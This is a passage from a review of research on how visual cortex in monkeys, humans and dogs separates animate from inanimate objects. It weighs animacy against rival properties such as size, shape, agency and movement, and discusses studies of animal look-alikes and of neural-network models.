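Mur and colleagues also found hints that animacy contributes less to the responses of monkey IT than to those of human IT, and that the difference between faces and bodies contributes more. With only two monkeys, they could not test this statistically. The small number of animals limits the whole comparison, because resampling the pictures can show that a result should hold for similar pictures, but not for other monkeys or people.

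The pictures also limit the conclusions, because every object was cut out and placed on a plain grey background, whereas animals and things normally appear in scenes. Every animate picture showed a face, a body or a body part, so the 92 pictures cannot distinguish a response to animals from a response to faces and bodies. The larger set used in monkeys is somewhat better. Its named animal categories contained 449 pictures, of which 145 were faces and 78 were fish, reptiles or insects, and the animate branch included most of them. Neither experiment was designed to separate animacy from size or shape, which are other candidates for the main axis of visual cortex, or to test whether responses change gradually from humans to insects.

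### When the signal appears

In the monkey recordings, the division emerged within 210 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Firing rates averaged over a window that ended at that point already separated animals from things. This average cannot show how the signal developed within the window, and fMRI is too slow to show it either.

Rogers, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy*, recorded from the surface of the left temporal lobe in eight patients awaiting surgery. Each patient had 16 to 24 electrodes on the underside of the lobe towards the front, further forward than most of the areas discussed so far. This region connects vision with language, smell, emotion and action. The patients named line drawings of animals and objects, and the researchers trained a separate classifier on each 50-millisecond stretch of the recording to tell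 animate from inanimate drawings. Accuracy rose above chance about 200 milliseconds after a drawing appeared and stayed there. The patients began to speak at 1,190 milliseconds on average, about a second after the animacy signal appeared.

The researchers then tested each classifier on the other moments of the recording. Classifiers trained on early moments worked only near those moments, which indicates that the pattern animals produced changed over time. Classifiers trained later worked over a wider range, and those trained after about half a second mostly worked for most of the recording.

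The change was concentrated at the front of the temporal lobe. Further back, animals went with positive voltages on the outer side and negative voltages on the inner side throughout. In the front part, a positive voltage mostly counted as evidence for an animal at 200 milliseconds and for a thing by 800. Classifiers trained on the front electrodes alone worked as reliably as those trained on the rear ones, which shows that the front part carries information about animacy. Without this result, the reversals might have meant little, because a classifier can give weight to an electrode merely to cancel noise from other electrodes.

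Rogers and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated network that links pictures to words and lets activity flow in both directions. The code in its deepest layer, where the two kinds of information meet, changed over time, while the code in layers nearer the input stayed stable. This could explain why fMRI studies often find categories in the rear part of the temporal lobe but miss them at the front. If the same voltage indicates an animal at one moment and an object at another, a measurement that averages over both moments can cancel the difference.

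The 200-millisecond figure applies to this region and this task, and areas further back may separate the classes sooner. The classifiers were also used only to detect animacy, so they cannot show whether the brain registers that something is an animal before it registers that it is a dog. That would be another sense in which the division could come first.

### Dogs

Monkeys and humans inherited IT from a common ancestor, so the division they share may have evolved only once. Dogs are a more independent case because their lineage separated from ours over 90 million years ago and their temporal lobe evolved separately from that of primates. For *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog* (2023), Boch, Wagner and colleagues scanned 40 people and 15 pet dogs trained to lie still without restraint or sedation. Both groups saw photographs of human and dog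 faces and bodies, and of inanimate objects such as toys. They also saw scrambled versions of the pictures, as a control for simple visual features. The researchers used one scanning run to find candidate regions in each brain and a second to measure those regions' responses.

In both species, regions in the occipital and temporal lobes responded more to faces and bodies than to objects. The dogs' early visual areas did not show this difference. In higher visual areas of both species, response patterns were also more similar across blocks of animate pictures than across blocks of inanimate pictures.

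Dogs and humans were less alike in the finer divisions. Humans had some regions that responded more to faces than to bodies and others that responded more to bodies. In dogs, the researchers found only a region that responded more to bodies, even with a lenient threshold. The difference remained when the analysis used random groups of 15 people, so the larger human sample does not explain it. In dogs but not in humans, brain areas that process smell also responded to faces with more consistent patterns than to objects.

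Boch and colleagues interpret the shared preference for animate pictures as convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at a similar solution. The last common ancestor of dogs and humans probably had a cortex made up mainly of basic sensory areas, so the two species probably did not inherit their higher visual areas from it. But pet dogs live in human homes and see many of the same things as their owners, so a shared environment could also explain the preference.

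A later experiment replaced the photographs with short videos, because movement is one of the clearest signs that something is alive. Fifteen family dogs and 13 people watched clips of dogs, humans, cats and cars, matched for brightness, contrast, colour and amount of motion. In both species, about a fifth of the cortex that responded to the videos responded more to the animate ones than to cars. Both species also had regions where the activity patterns for an animal and a car differed more than the patterns for two animals.

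The human brain responded to dogs, humans and cats much more similarly than the dog brain did. In humans, 31% of the visually responsive cortex responded more to each of the three animals than to cars, compared with 2% in dogs. Of the animate-preferring voxels in dogs, 87% responded most strongly to other dogs, whereas the regions that Boch and colleagues studied had shown no such preference. Dogs' blurrier vision probably doesn't explain the difference between the species, since it should make the three kinds of animal look more alike. Cars were the only inanimate objects in the videos, so the preference for animals may not hold against other inanimate objects. The dog brain may have a single category of animals, or it may have several largely separate responses to them, each stronger than its response to a car.

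## Whether animacy is the main axis of visual cortex

The experiments on monkeys, humans and dogs found different responses to animals and things, but they did not test whether other properties of the same objects explained the difference. *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* (Thorat, Proklova and Peelen, 2019) describes a "broad consensus" that the distinction between animate and inanimate objects is the first principle of organization in that region. The main alternatives are an object's real-world size, its shape, and several properties that usually go with being an animal, such as the ability to move.

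### Animals, large objects and small objects

Konkle and Caramazza (2013), in *Tripartite Organization of the Ventral Stream by Animacy and Object Size*, scanned 15 people while they looked at 240 pictures on a white background, 60 each of big animals, small animals, big man-made objects and small man-made objects. A person could hold any of the small items in one or two hands, while the big ones were at least the size of a chair.

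Konkle and Caramazza placed a chain of overlapping spheres along a path that crosses the underside of the brain and continues up its side, and measured the response to each group in each sphere. Responses peaked five times along the path, first for big objects, then for animals, small objects, animals again and big objects again. Big and small animals had almost the same profile, so the researchers divided the cortex into three kinds of zone instead of four. The zones match the known specialised areas well. An animal zone contained 97% of the voxels in face-selective areas, and a big-object zone contained 94% of those in scene-selective areas.

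The correlations between the four profiles show how strong animacy was compared with size:

| | small animals | big animals | small objects | big objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small animals | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| big animals | 0.98 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| small objects | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.89 |
| big objects | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1 |

We can analyze these numbers in the same way as the shared features of the cat, horse, cup and van. If all four profiles have the same variance, animacy accounts for 76% of the variance between them, size for 12% and the interaction for 12%. Size and the interaction are equal, as they would be if size mattered only among objects. A cluster tree also splits animals from objects first. But small objects were almost as similar to small animals (0.88) as to big objects (0.89), and the small-object zone responded second most strongly to animals, so the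 boundary between animate and inanimate is weak in that part of the cortex.

Konkle and Caramazza call animacy the strongest modulator of the responses but "not the largest grouping factor". The underside and the side of the brain have the same sequence of zones, whereas if animacy were the largest factor, all the responses to animals might lie on the underside and all the responses to objects on the side. Some other difference must therefore separate the two surfaces. One candidate is movement, since the side of the brain is more sensitive to it.

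They offer two explanations for the three zones, and both could be true. The first is that people use small objects with their hands and find their way by large ones, but with an animal of any size they mainly need to work out what it intends. The second is that the zones reflect typical shapes. Big objects may tend to have straight edges and small ones to be rounder, while animals of all sizes have similar arrangements of parts.

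### A map taken from a neural network

Konkle and Caramazza chose animacy and size in advance. In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020) instead took their axes from AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to label photographs from ImageNet. They gave it 1,224 images (51 objects from 24 angles each) and applied principal component analysis to the activity in fc6, the first layer after the convolutional ones.

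The researchers interpreted the first two components by looking at the images at either end of each. The first ran from stubby objects, which are compact, to spiky ones, which are long or have thin parts that stick out. The second ran from animate to inanimate objects. Together they divide objects into four quadrants, with faces among the stubby animate objects and most bodies among the spiky animate ones. Among inanimate objects, a camera is stubby and a tripod is spiky.

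Recordings from macaque IT matched this plan. Each cell's response rose steadily along one direction in the space, and cells with similar directions lay together in four networks of patches, one for each quadrant. Researchers already knew of the face and body patches. Bao and colleagues found the network for spiky inanimate objects by electrically stimulating one patch and seeing which others became active. They then used fMRI with pictures from all four quadrants and found a complete map, including patches for stubby inanimate objects. The map repeats at three stages of IT, and the cells' responses depend less on viewing angle at each successive stage. In Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson*, Bao says this is the first case he knows of in which a deep network correctly predicted an unknown feature of the brain.

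The map's axes came from the network, however, so the map is not an independent discovery of animacy in the brain. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025) defines object space as the first two principal components of AlexNet's fc6 features. People had labelled the photographs that AlexNet learned from, and other people chose the 51 objects and named the axes. The recordings show that these two directions also organize monkey IT, but an analysis of the monkeys' responses without the network might not have found animacy among the two largest axes.

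The label given to the second axis also depends on the images. When Bao and colleagues recalculated the components from 1,593 other pictures, the second one ran from curved to straight-edged shapes and no longer clearly from animate to inanimate. Huang, Song and Liu (2022), in *Real-world size of objects serves as an axis of object space*, gave AlexNet 50,000 photographs and analysed its fourth convolutional layer. That layer's second component followed the logarithm of an object's real-world size, and removing it lowered the network's accuracy at naming objects from 52.6% to 48.5%. The two results need not conflict, because pictures from earlier experiments on size also line up from big to small in Bao and colleagues' space. One direction in a network can follow animacy, curvature and size at once if the three are correlated in the pictures.

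Further tests suggest that the patches respond to visual features rather than to the idea of an animal. Bao and colleagues got a similar map with silhouettes, and with "fake objects" that fell in the face quadrant but no longer looked like faces. The tree shrew study found cells as early as V2 that were tuned to directions in the same space, so this tuning is not by itself evidence that the brain represents animals as a category.

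There may also be more than two axes. Bao and colleagues found no clustering of cells beyond the first two components, but *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* (2023) describes a layout with many more dimensions. It used independent component analysis to extract 25 components from AlexNet's activity in the next layer, fc7. This method is used to find statistically independent sources and, unlike principal component analysis, does not rank them by variance, so none of the 25 comes first.

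### Animacy against aspect ratio

The monkey experiment had a confound. In its pictures, faces were always stubby and bodies were mostly spiky, so a difference between faces and bodies could look like a difference in shape. For *Category Trumps Shape as an Organizational Principle of Object Space* (Yargholi and Op de Beeck, 2023), the researchers therefore made a set of 52 pictures of faces, bodies, man-made objects and natural objects. Each category had six stubby items, six spiky ones and one in between. They measured spikiness by the aspect ratio

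*P*² / (4π*A*),

where *P* is the length of an object's outline and *A* is its area. A circle has a value of 1, a square 1.27 and a strip ten times as long as it is wide 3.85.

With these pictures, fMRI in humans showed strong effects of animacy and category in object-selective cortex and little effect of aspect ratio. V1 distinguished stubby from spiky objects more strongly than object-selective cortex did. Object-selective cortex still carried some information about aspect ratio, mainly for inanimate objects, but Yargholi and Op de Beeck concluded that aspect ratio has no special role in the large-scale layout of this cortex.

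Coggan and Tong (2023), in *Spikiness and animacy as potential organising principles of human ventral visual cortex*, were more favourable to aspect ratio. They showed the monkey study's pictures to ten people in a 7-tesla scanner and found activation across large parts of human IT when they contrasted the quadrants. They did not find the clear sequence of complete maps seen in macaques, and the responses to spikiness and animacy overlapped heavily with the areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes. They still consider spikiness a promising principle, but because they used the original objects, they could not separate it from category as cleanly as Yargholi and Op de Beeck could.

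*Mapping object space dimensions* (Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers, 2025) tested whether timing and visual detail could explain the disagreement. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 people using electroencephalography (EEG), which can follow changes from one millisecond to the next. The participants saw the 52 pictures and their silhouettes at five per second. For each moment in the recordings, the researchers trained a classifier to read each property from the EEG signal.

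| Property | Chance | Best accuracy, full pictures | Best accuracy, silhouettes | First peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stubby or spiky | 50% | 57% | 63% | 93 ms |
| animate or inanimate | 50% | 61.5% | 56% | 118 ms |
| which of four categories | 25% | 35.5% | 31% | 125 ms |

The aspect ratio signal peaked before the animacy signal. It was weaker and briefer than the animacy signal with full pictures, but stronger with silhouettes. The two signals were at least partly separate, since a classifier trained to tell animals from things using only stubby items also worked on spiky ones, and a classifier for aspect ratio trained on animals also worked on things.

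Kidder and colleagues suggest that fMRI may be too slow to pick up the brief response to aspect ratio. They also point out that the macaques saw silhouettes as well as full pictures, and were unfamiliar with objects such as cameras and wheelchairs. The brain may rely more on an object's outline when it has less information about what the object is.

But the early EEG signal may not come from the areas in dispute. Between 50 and 150 milliseconds, it was strongest at the back of the head, and Yargholi and Op de Beeck had found aspect ratio most clearly in V1. Scalp recordings cannot locate a signal precisely enough to rule out an early visual area such as V1 as the source.

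The slowness of fMRI cannot be the whole explanation either, because newer fMRI experiments have found responses to spikiness in later areas. *The coding of spiky objects in human occipitotemporal and posterior parietal cortices* (2025) used spiky and stubby objects matched for category and simple visual features. Some human areas responded more strongly to the spiky objects, whether or not they were animate, but none responded more strongly to the stubby ones. In *Spikiness and inanimacy mediate tool representation in the human occipitotemporal cortex*, Hu, Chun and Xu (2026) report that other regions respond more strongly to either animate or inanimate objects, regardless of spikiness. Human visual cortex therefore responds to both properties, but its responses do not form the four-quadrant map found in macaques.

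Visual cortex also distinguishes animals from inanimate objects when experimenters try to match their shapes. *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex* (Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen, 2016) compared animals with things of nearly the same shape, such as a snake and a rope, and found that parts of the cortex still responded more strongly to the animals. He, Hung and Cheung (2020) used round and elongated animals and tools. Activity in animal- and tool-selective areas distinguished round from elongated objects, but it distinguished animals from tools more accurately.

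In monkeys, shape may matter more than animacy. Baldassi and colleagues (2013) recorded from 94 IT neurons in two animals and found that shape similarity accounted for the structure of the responses better than semantic category did. This fits the hint from Mur and colleagues that animacy contributes less to monkey IT than to human IT, although Kiani and colleagues, using many more neurons and pictures, found a clear division between animate and inanimate objects.

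### Fifteen properties compared

The studies of size and aspect ratio each compared animacy with one or two rival properties. *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex* (Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart, 2026) compared 15 properties at once. It used existing fMRI data from three people, each of whom had seen 8,640 varied, naturalistic photographs, 12 for each of 720 kinds of object. Many paid online workers had rated the objects. To rate size, for example, they placed an object's name on a scale from a grain of sand to an aircraft carrier.

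Besides animacy and size, the properties were naturalness, agency, humanness, the ability to move, the ability to be moved, manipulability, heaviness, hardness, curvature, cuteness, preciousness, pleasantness and arousal. Many of these are correlated. Animacy correlated most strongly with naturalness and agency, and size with heaviness.

The researchers first checked for the older layout. All three people had its alternating zones of preference for animate and inanimate objects, so the earlier result extends to far more varied pictures. The map of size was more fragmented than before. An additional zone between the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area preferred small objects, and parts of the face area preferred large objects.

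Stoinski and colleagues did not find the three-part layout when they compared the largest and smallest quarters of the animals (24 kinds each) and of the inanimate objects (130 kinds each). The fusiform face area and the extrastriate body area, which responds most to bodies, both responded more to large animals than to small ones. The region between them, where Konkle and Caramazza had found a preference for small objects, responded most strongly to small animals. The larger difference between big and small animals remained with only the categories from the original experiments, so the wider choice of animals does not explain it.

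#### Smoothness

Stoinski and colleagues reasoned that a main organizing property should produce a smooth map, in which neighbouring points on the cortex have similar preferences. They measured the roughness of each map as

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ |*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ| / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ,

where *f*ᵢ is the strength and direction of the preference at point *i*, and the weight *w*ᵢⱼ gets smaller as two points get further apart. Pairs more than 9 millimetres apart do not count. The researchers put all the maps on the same scale first, so a property could not score well just because its effects were weak.

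All 15 properties produced smoother maps than a control with the ratings shuffled among the objects. Neither animacy nor size stood out. The ability to move gave a smoother map than naturalness, although naturalness correlates more strongly with animacy. Many maps also stayed broad and smooth after the researchers removed everything the ratings and brain responses shared with animacy, so correlation with animacy does not fully explain those maps.

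#### Variance explained

The second test measured how well each property predicted responses to objects that the researchers had left out when fitting the model. This is hard to judge when the properties are correlated. Suppose that animacy alone explains 20% of the variance, the ability to move alone explains 22%, and both together explain 24%. If each property gets credit only for what it adds to the other, animacy gets 2% and the ability to move gets 4%, although each predicts the responses well alone.

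Hierarchical partitioning avoids this by averaging what a property adds across all possible combinations of the others. In the example, animacy adds 20 points to a model with no properties and 2 points to a model that already includes the ability to move, for an average of 11. The ability to move averages 13. With 15 properties, there are 32,767 possible models, and the researchers fitted them all. The leading properties varied by region:

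| Region | Preference in the three-part layout | Best predictors alone | Largest average addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| fusiform face area | animals | ability to move, agency | ability to move, with a large contribution from humanness |
| extrastriate body area | animals | ability to move, agency | ability to move |
| between these two areas | small objects | size, heaviness | size and heaviness, by a small margin |
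| parahippocampal and occipital place areas | large objects | size, heaviness | ability to be moved, slightly ahead of size |

Animacy contributed in several regions, but in the face and body areas, where its effect should be strongest, the ability to move contributed considerably more. The ability to move and humanness still contributed most there after the researchers removed naturalness, heaviness and agency, which nearly duplicate animacy, from the comparison. Overlap with those properties therefore does not fully explain animacy's smaller contribution. Stoinski and colleagues conclude that no property dominates throughout the cortex. If they had to choose one, they would choose the ability to move, but its advantage is concentrated around the face and body areas.

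The ranking depends partly on the objects and the ratings. If 24 kinds of animal were a quarter of all the kinds in the set, about 96 of the 720 objects, or 13%, were non-human animals. The division between animals and everything else would then have less than half the variance it would have if half the objects were animals. The animacy ratings may also mix being an animal with being alive, which would help explain why they correlate strongly with naturalness. Fruit and vegetables fell on the inanimate side in the 2008 brain data, so the ability to move could predict the responses better partly because it separates animals from plants more clearly.

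Humanness and the ability to move might also have explained responses in the face and body areas because those areas respond to faces and bodies themselves. The analysis did not separate the ratings from responses to those categories. The models were linear, and curvature was the only one of the 15 properties that described an object's shape. An unrated visual feature could explain more than any of them.

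### One of several related axes

Animacy is a strong axis of human visual cortex. It appears with varied photographs as well as cut-out pictures, and it remains when animals and things have matching shapes. The evidence that it is the strongest axis comes mainly from picture sets like Konkle and Caramazza's, in which half the pictures show animals and the only competing property is size. In the comparison of 15 properties, animacy was one of several correlated axes, and it was not the best predictor even in the areas that respond more to animals.

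These axes are hard to rank because most animals move by themselves, act on their own and look more like humans than a cup does. In most collections of pictures, any of these properties produces much the same map as animacy. Researchers can separate the properties only by using objects that have some of them and lack others, such as a car, which moves but is not alive, or a coral, which is an animal but stays in one place.

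## What visual cortex treats as animate

The cortex could separate animals from things by detecting any of several properties that most animals share. The table shows how five definitions of "animate", each based on one such property, classify four objects differently.

| "Animate" means | Mushroom | Ladybird | Mug shaped like a cow | Triangle that seems to chase another shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
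| being alive | yes | yes | no | no |
| resembling a human | no | slightly | slightly | no |
| being able to think and feel | no | slightly | no | apparently |
| looking like an animal | no | yes | yes | no |
| having a face or a body | no | yes | yes | no |

The last two definitions agree on all four objects, because a face and a body are most of what makes something look like an animal. Experimenters have found these two definitions especially hard to separate.

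### Living things that are not animals

Being alive is the easiest definition to reject, since fruit and vegetables fell on the inanimate side in the 2008 brain data.

Jozwik and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, compared five definitions of animacy: being alive, looking like an animal, having agency, being able to move and being unpredictable. They used a search algorithm to choose 128 pictures in which these properties varied as independently as possible. Nineteen people judged the pictures and had their brain activity measured with fMRI and EEG. Every property except being alive explained some of the variation in the brain responses, but the five together explained people's similarity judgments better than they explained the brain responses.

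In *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space*, Leys, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that EEG responses matched "looking like an animal" most closely. This property also most consistently separated pictures with faces and bodies from pictures without them. The experiment is therefore evidence against defining animacy as being alive, but it cannot show whether the brain responds to animal appearance in general or to faces and bodies in particular.

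### From primates to insects

Connolly and colleagues (2012), in *The representation of biological classes in the human brain*, and Sha and colleagues (2015), in *The animacy continuum in the human ventral vision pathway*, found that the response to animals in human visual cortex is graded, from primates to insects. Species near the insect end evoked patterns close to those for artefacts. One interpretation is that the cortex registers how much an animal seems to have a mind like ours.

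Researchers usually measure such a gradation by training a classifier to separate the response patterns for animals from those for inanimate things, then using each new object's distance from the classifier's boundary as its animacy score. This method would produce a gradation even if the cortex had only two sharp classes, because noise alone would give every animal a slightly different score. But noise would order the animals differently in each person, so a real gradation should produce a similar order across people.

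In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat and colleagues looked for properties that could predict the order. The first was agency, which they defined as the capacity to think and feel. Sixteen people rated 40 animals from 0 to 100 for thoughtfulness, including planning and having intentions, and for feelings, including empathy and sensation. The two sets of ratings agreed as closely as their reliability allowed, so they were averaged.

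The second property was visual categorizability, or how easily an animal's appearance identifies it as an animal. A cat, for example, is easier to categorize than a stingray. To measure this, the researchers trained a classifier on the last layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to label ImageNet photographs, and used each animal's distance from the classifier's boundary as its score. They also timed people searching for one odd picture among 15 copies of another. People take longer to find a dog among cats than among cups, so the times for many pairs show which pictures look alike. A classifier trained on these times gave each animal a second score.

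Four-legged mammals tend to score highly on both agency and categorizability, which makes it hard to separate the two. But a dolphin seems to have a richer mind than a trout without being much easier to recognise as an animal. Thorat and colleagues chose 12 of the 40 animals so that agency was almost unrelated to the network's measure of categorizability. They scanned 17 people while showing them four photographs of each animal, along with photographs of humans, cars, chairs and plants.

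Humans had the highest animacy scores in ventral temporal cortex, and reptiles and insects had the lowest. On average, the classifier put reptiles and insects on the inanimate side. The position of the boundary depends on which pictures the researchers used to train the classifier, so this result does not mean that the cortex responds to a snake as it does to a chair. In Kiani and colleagues' recordings from monkeys, responses to the bodies of fish, reptiles and insects formed their own cluster on the animate side.

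Thorat and colleagues compared each person's ranking with the two properties using Kendall's rank correlation. This correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.30 means that the rankings agree on 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

| Predictor of the animacy ranking | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
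|---|---|---|
| agency | 0.30 | 65% |
| visual categorizability | 0.23 | 61.5% |
| agency, after removing categorizability | 0.23 | 61.5% |
| categorizability, after removing agency | 0.12 | 56% |
| both together | 0.37 | 68.5% |
| noise ceiling | 0.39 | 69.5% |

Both properties contributed, and together they explained nearly all of the ranking that people shared. But the rankings agreed only weakly from person to person (the noise ceiling was low), so with less noisy data, a third property might prove to matter too.

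The independent effect of agency appeared mostly in the front part of ventral temporal cortex, about two centimetres forward of the areas that showed an independent effect of categorizability. Thorat and colleagues suggest that the front part may represent agency in a way that does not depend on vision, or that areas involved in social thinking may send signals back to it.

A third possibility is that the visual system infers agency from appearance. In a supplementary analysis, the last-layer features of a network trained only to label photographs predicted people's agency ratings. Agency is also hard to separate from likeness to humans, since people tend to attribute the most thought and feeling to the animals most like themselves. Thorat and colleagues accept that their result may reflect a human-centred arrangement.

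Movement can suggest agency even when an object does not look like an animal. Thorat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which simple geometric shapes that moved as if they had goals evoked animal-like responses in ventral temporal cortex. The shapes had no eyes, limbs or fur, so such features cannot explain the responses. However, these experiments do not show that agency determines the response to a still photograph, which contains no movement.

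### Objects that look like animals

A mug shaped like a cow looks like an animal but has no agency. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues used nine such look-alikes in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (2019). Each belonged to a set of three pictures, such as a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring. The look-alike matched the ordinary object in kind, size and use, and the animal in appearance.

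If animacy determines the responses, look-alikes should evoke patterns similar to those for ordinary objects and different from those for animals. If appearance determines them, the reverse should be true. Both accounts predict that animals will differ from ordinary objects and that pictures of the same kind will be similar. They agree on 189 of the 351 pairs among the 27 pictures and disagree on the other 162, so their predicted matrices correlate at only 0.07 and the experiment can test the two accounts almost independently.

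The researchers compared these predictions with people's judgments, the last layers of two networks trained on ImageNet, and fMRI data from 16 people. People made the judgments in an arrangement task like the one Mur and colleagues used.

| | Correlation with animacy | Correlation with appearance |
|---|---|---|
| human similarity judgments | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

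People took both animacy and appearance into account but gave more weight to animacy. The networks grouped animal look-alikes with ordinary objects and showed no effect of appearance. In ventral occipitotemporal cortex, by contrast, the response to a cow-shaped mug was more like the response to a cow than to an ordinary mug.

This result held under both sets of instructions. In some scanning runs, people reported whether each picture showed a living animal, and in others, whether it looked like one. The first task required them to group objects that looked like animals with other objects, but appearance still explained the responses in visual cortex better than animacy did.

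The cortex was somewhat sensitive to the difference between a real animal and a look-alike. In the front part of the region, both predictions correlated with the responses, and look-alikes formed a group distinguishable from real animals, though they were further from ordinary objects. The separation from real animals might reflect knowledge that a mug is not alive, or a visible difference such as glaze instead of fur. In the rear part, only appearance had a reliable effect.

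Individual objects showed a similar imbalance. In the front part, the response to a duck-shaped kettle was more like the response to a duck than the responses to other animals, but it was not reliably more like the response to an ordinary kettle than the responses to other objects. This is odd for a system that is supposed to identify objects, and Bracci and colleagues suggest that the cortex represents information about animals at the expense of information about things. They speculate that evolution favoured this bias because mistaking a bush for a lion is less dangerous than mistaking a lion for a bush.

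The result also offers another explanation for the gradation among animals. Insects may evoke less animal-like patterns because their eyes and mouths are less conspicuous than a dog's, rather than because people think insects have simpler minds.

The networks' performance does not show that they had a better understanding of what is alive. They were trained to label kinds of animals and objects, which did not require any information about whether a mug can think or move. They also grouped images more by animacy than by appearance in every layer, including the early ones, which respond to simple features such as edges and textures, so some of the separation may come from simple visual differences between real animals and manufactured objects.

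EEG recordings suggest that the animal bias arises quickly. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) found that look-alikes at first evoked patterns very similar to those for animals and very different from those for ordinary objects. Signals reflecting what the look-alikes really were, and effects of the task, appeared later and were weaker. The researchers conclude that the bias arises as signals first pass forward through the visual system, before feedback from later areas has much influence.

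### Networks trained on look-alikes

If the bias arises that early, a network without feedback should be able to reproduce it. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) investigated what kind of training would be enough. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and retrained its last two layers to sort pictures into two classes, grouping look-alikes with animals in one version and with ordinary objects in the other. They then tested both versions on 99 new pictures, 33 each of animals, look-alikes and ordinary objects.

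The researchers also tested networks with other properties that might explain the human bias. Two had been retrained on broader categories without any look-alikes, one to separate animals from objects and the other to separate faces, bodies and objects. A third had been trained on photographs with altered textures, which made it rely more on shape. A fourth had been trained on Ecoset, a collection whose categories are closer to those that matter in everyday life. A fifth had feedback connections. A sixth, CLIP, had been trained to match pictures with captions, which let the researchers test whether language would help.

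The table gives the average distance between look-alikes and each of the other two kinds of picture. A value below 1 means the two kinds are closer than the average pair in that network.

| Network | From look-alikes to animals | From look-alikes to objects |
|---|---|---|
| standard AlexNet | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| trained to group look-alikes with animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| trained to group look-alikes with objects | 1.70 | 0.37 |
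| trained on animals and objects | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| trained on faces, bodies and objects | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| trained to rely on shape | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| trained on everyday categories | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| with feedback connections | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| CLIP | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Only the network trained to group look-alikes with animals had the human bias. Training on animals and objects without look-alikes increased the difference from humans, which shows that a network can learn to separate animals from objects clearly and still classify look-alikes differently than humans do. In supplementary tests, a network trained on faces, one trained on videos of actions and one trained without labels also lacked the bias.

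CLIP was the second closest to humans, placing look-alikes exactly halfway between animals and objects. Duyck and colleagues also tested a captioning system built on CLIP, and its captions mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of the nine original look-alikes. It described the cow-shaped mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it, which is accurate but doesn't establish whether the mug belongs with animals or objects.

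Some of the differences in the table are exaggerated because several of the retrained networks have only two output units. The correlation between two pairs of numbers can only be 1 or −1, so any two pictures count as either identical or exact opposites. In the layer before the output, which has many more units, the main comparison gave the same result but with smaller differences.

The network with the human bias also matched the brain data better. Its dissimilarities correlated with those in the front part of ventral cortex at 0.18, compared with 0.08 for standard AlexNet and 0.11 for the network trained the opposite way. A correlation of 0.18 still leaves most of the variation in the brain data unexplained.

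Duyck and colleagues think people probably acquire the bias in childhood. Infants often play with toy animals before they see the real ones, and adults call a toy dog a dog. But the network learned the bias because the experimenters put it into the labels, which shows that training can produce such a bias but not that it did so in humans. The researchers acknowledge that evolution could also have produced it. Studies of how infants and monkeys respond to look-alikes could help distinguish the two explanations.

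### Faces and bodies

Look-alikes usually have eyes, a mouth or limbs, so the bias towards animal appearance may be a response to faces and bodies. The same could be true of the gradation from primates to insects. Ritchie and colleagues tested this in *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* (2021), with pictures of 24 animals from six groups: two of mammals, and one each of birds, reptiles and amphibians, fish, and invertebrates such as insects. One picture showed each animal's face and another showed its body. There were also six pictures of orchids, fruit, vegetables and mushrooms.

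Every group contains equal numbers of face and body pictures, so the design separates an animal's position in the hierarchy from whether the picture shows a face or a body. The researchers could then test whether the hierarchy still explained anything after accounting for how much each face or body resembled a human one.

In the fMRI results summarised by Leys and colleagues, resemblance to human faces and bodies accounted for most of the explained variation in the similarity of response patterns, and the animacy hierarchy typically explained nothing more. An area that responds strongly to human faces will respond fairly well to a monkey's face, less well to a fish's and weakly to an insect's. If other areas do the same for bodies, the responses will rank animals from primates to insects even though no area represents the hierarchy itself. Ritchie and colleagues therefore conclude that graded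 responses to faces and bodies "masquerade" as an animacy continuum.

Leys and colleagues showed the same pictures to 25 people while recording EEG. They trained classifiers on the recordings to distinguish faces from bodies, the higher three groups of animals from the lower three, and animals from the six plants and fungi. Accuracy for all three distinctions began to rise about 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared. For the first two, it peaked at about 150 milliseconds and then declined. This similar timing fits the idea that the two effects have a common source, although separate properties could also peak at the same time.

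The classifiers' accuracy at distinguishing animals from the other pictures had no clear peak. Between 124 and 180 milliseconds they detected this distinction less accurately than the other two, but after 400 milliseconds it was the only one they could still detect. Leys and colleagues suggest that this later signal may reflect the concept of an animal, apart from its appearance. If so, a brain could register animal-like features before the category itself.

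The evidence for this later signal is limited because only six pictures showed something other than an animal. The classifiers were trained and tested on the same pictures, though in different runs, so they may have learned features of those six pictures instead of a general category. In an analysis of similarities between individual pictures, the correlation with animacy was strongest late in the response but was not significant at any single moment. All six pictures showed plants or fungi, so the signal could not have been a distinction between living and non-living things.

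The results for faces and bodies also suggest that some of the effect Thorat and colleagues attribute to agency, the capacity to think and feel, could come from how human an animal's face and body look. A chimpanzee scores higher than a beetle on both agency and human likeness. The study controlled for two measures of how easily people or a network could recognise an animal as an animal, but neither measured human likeness.

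### Visual features and meaning

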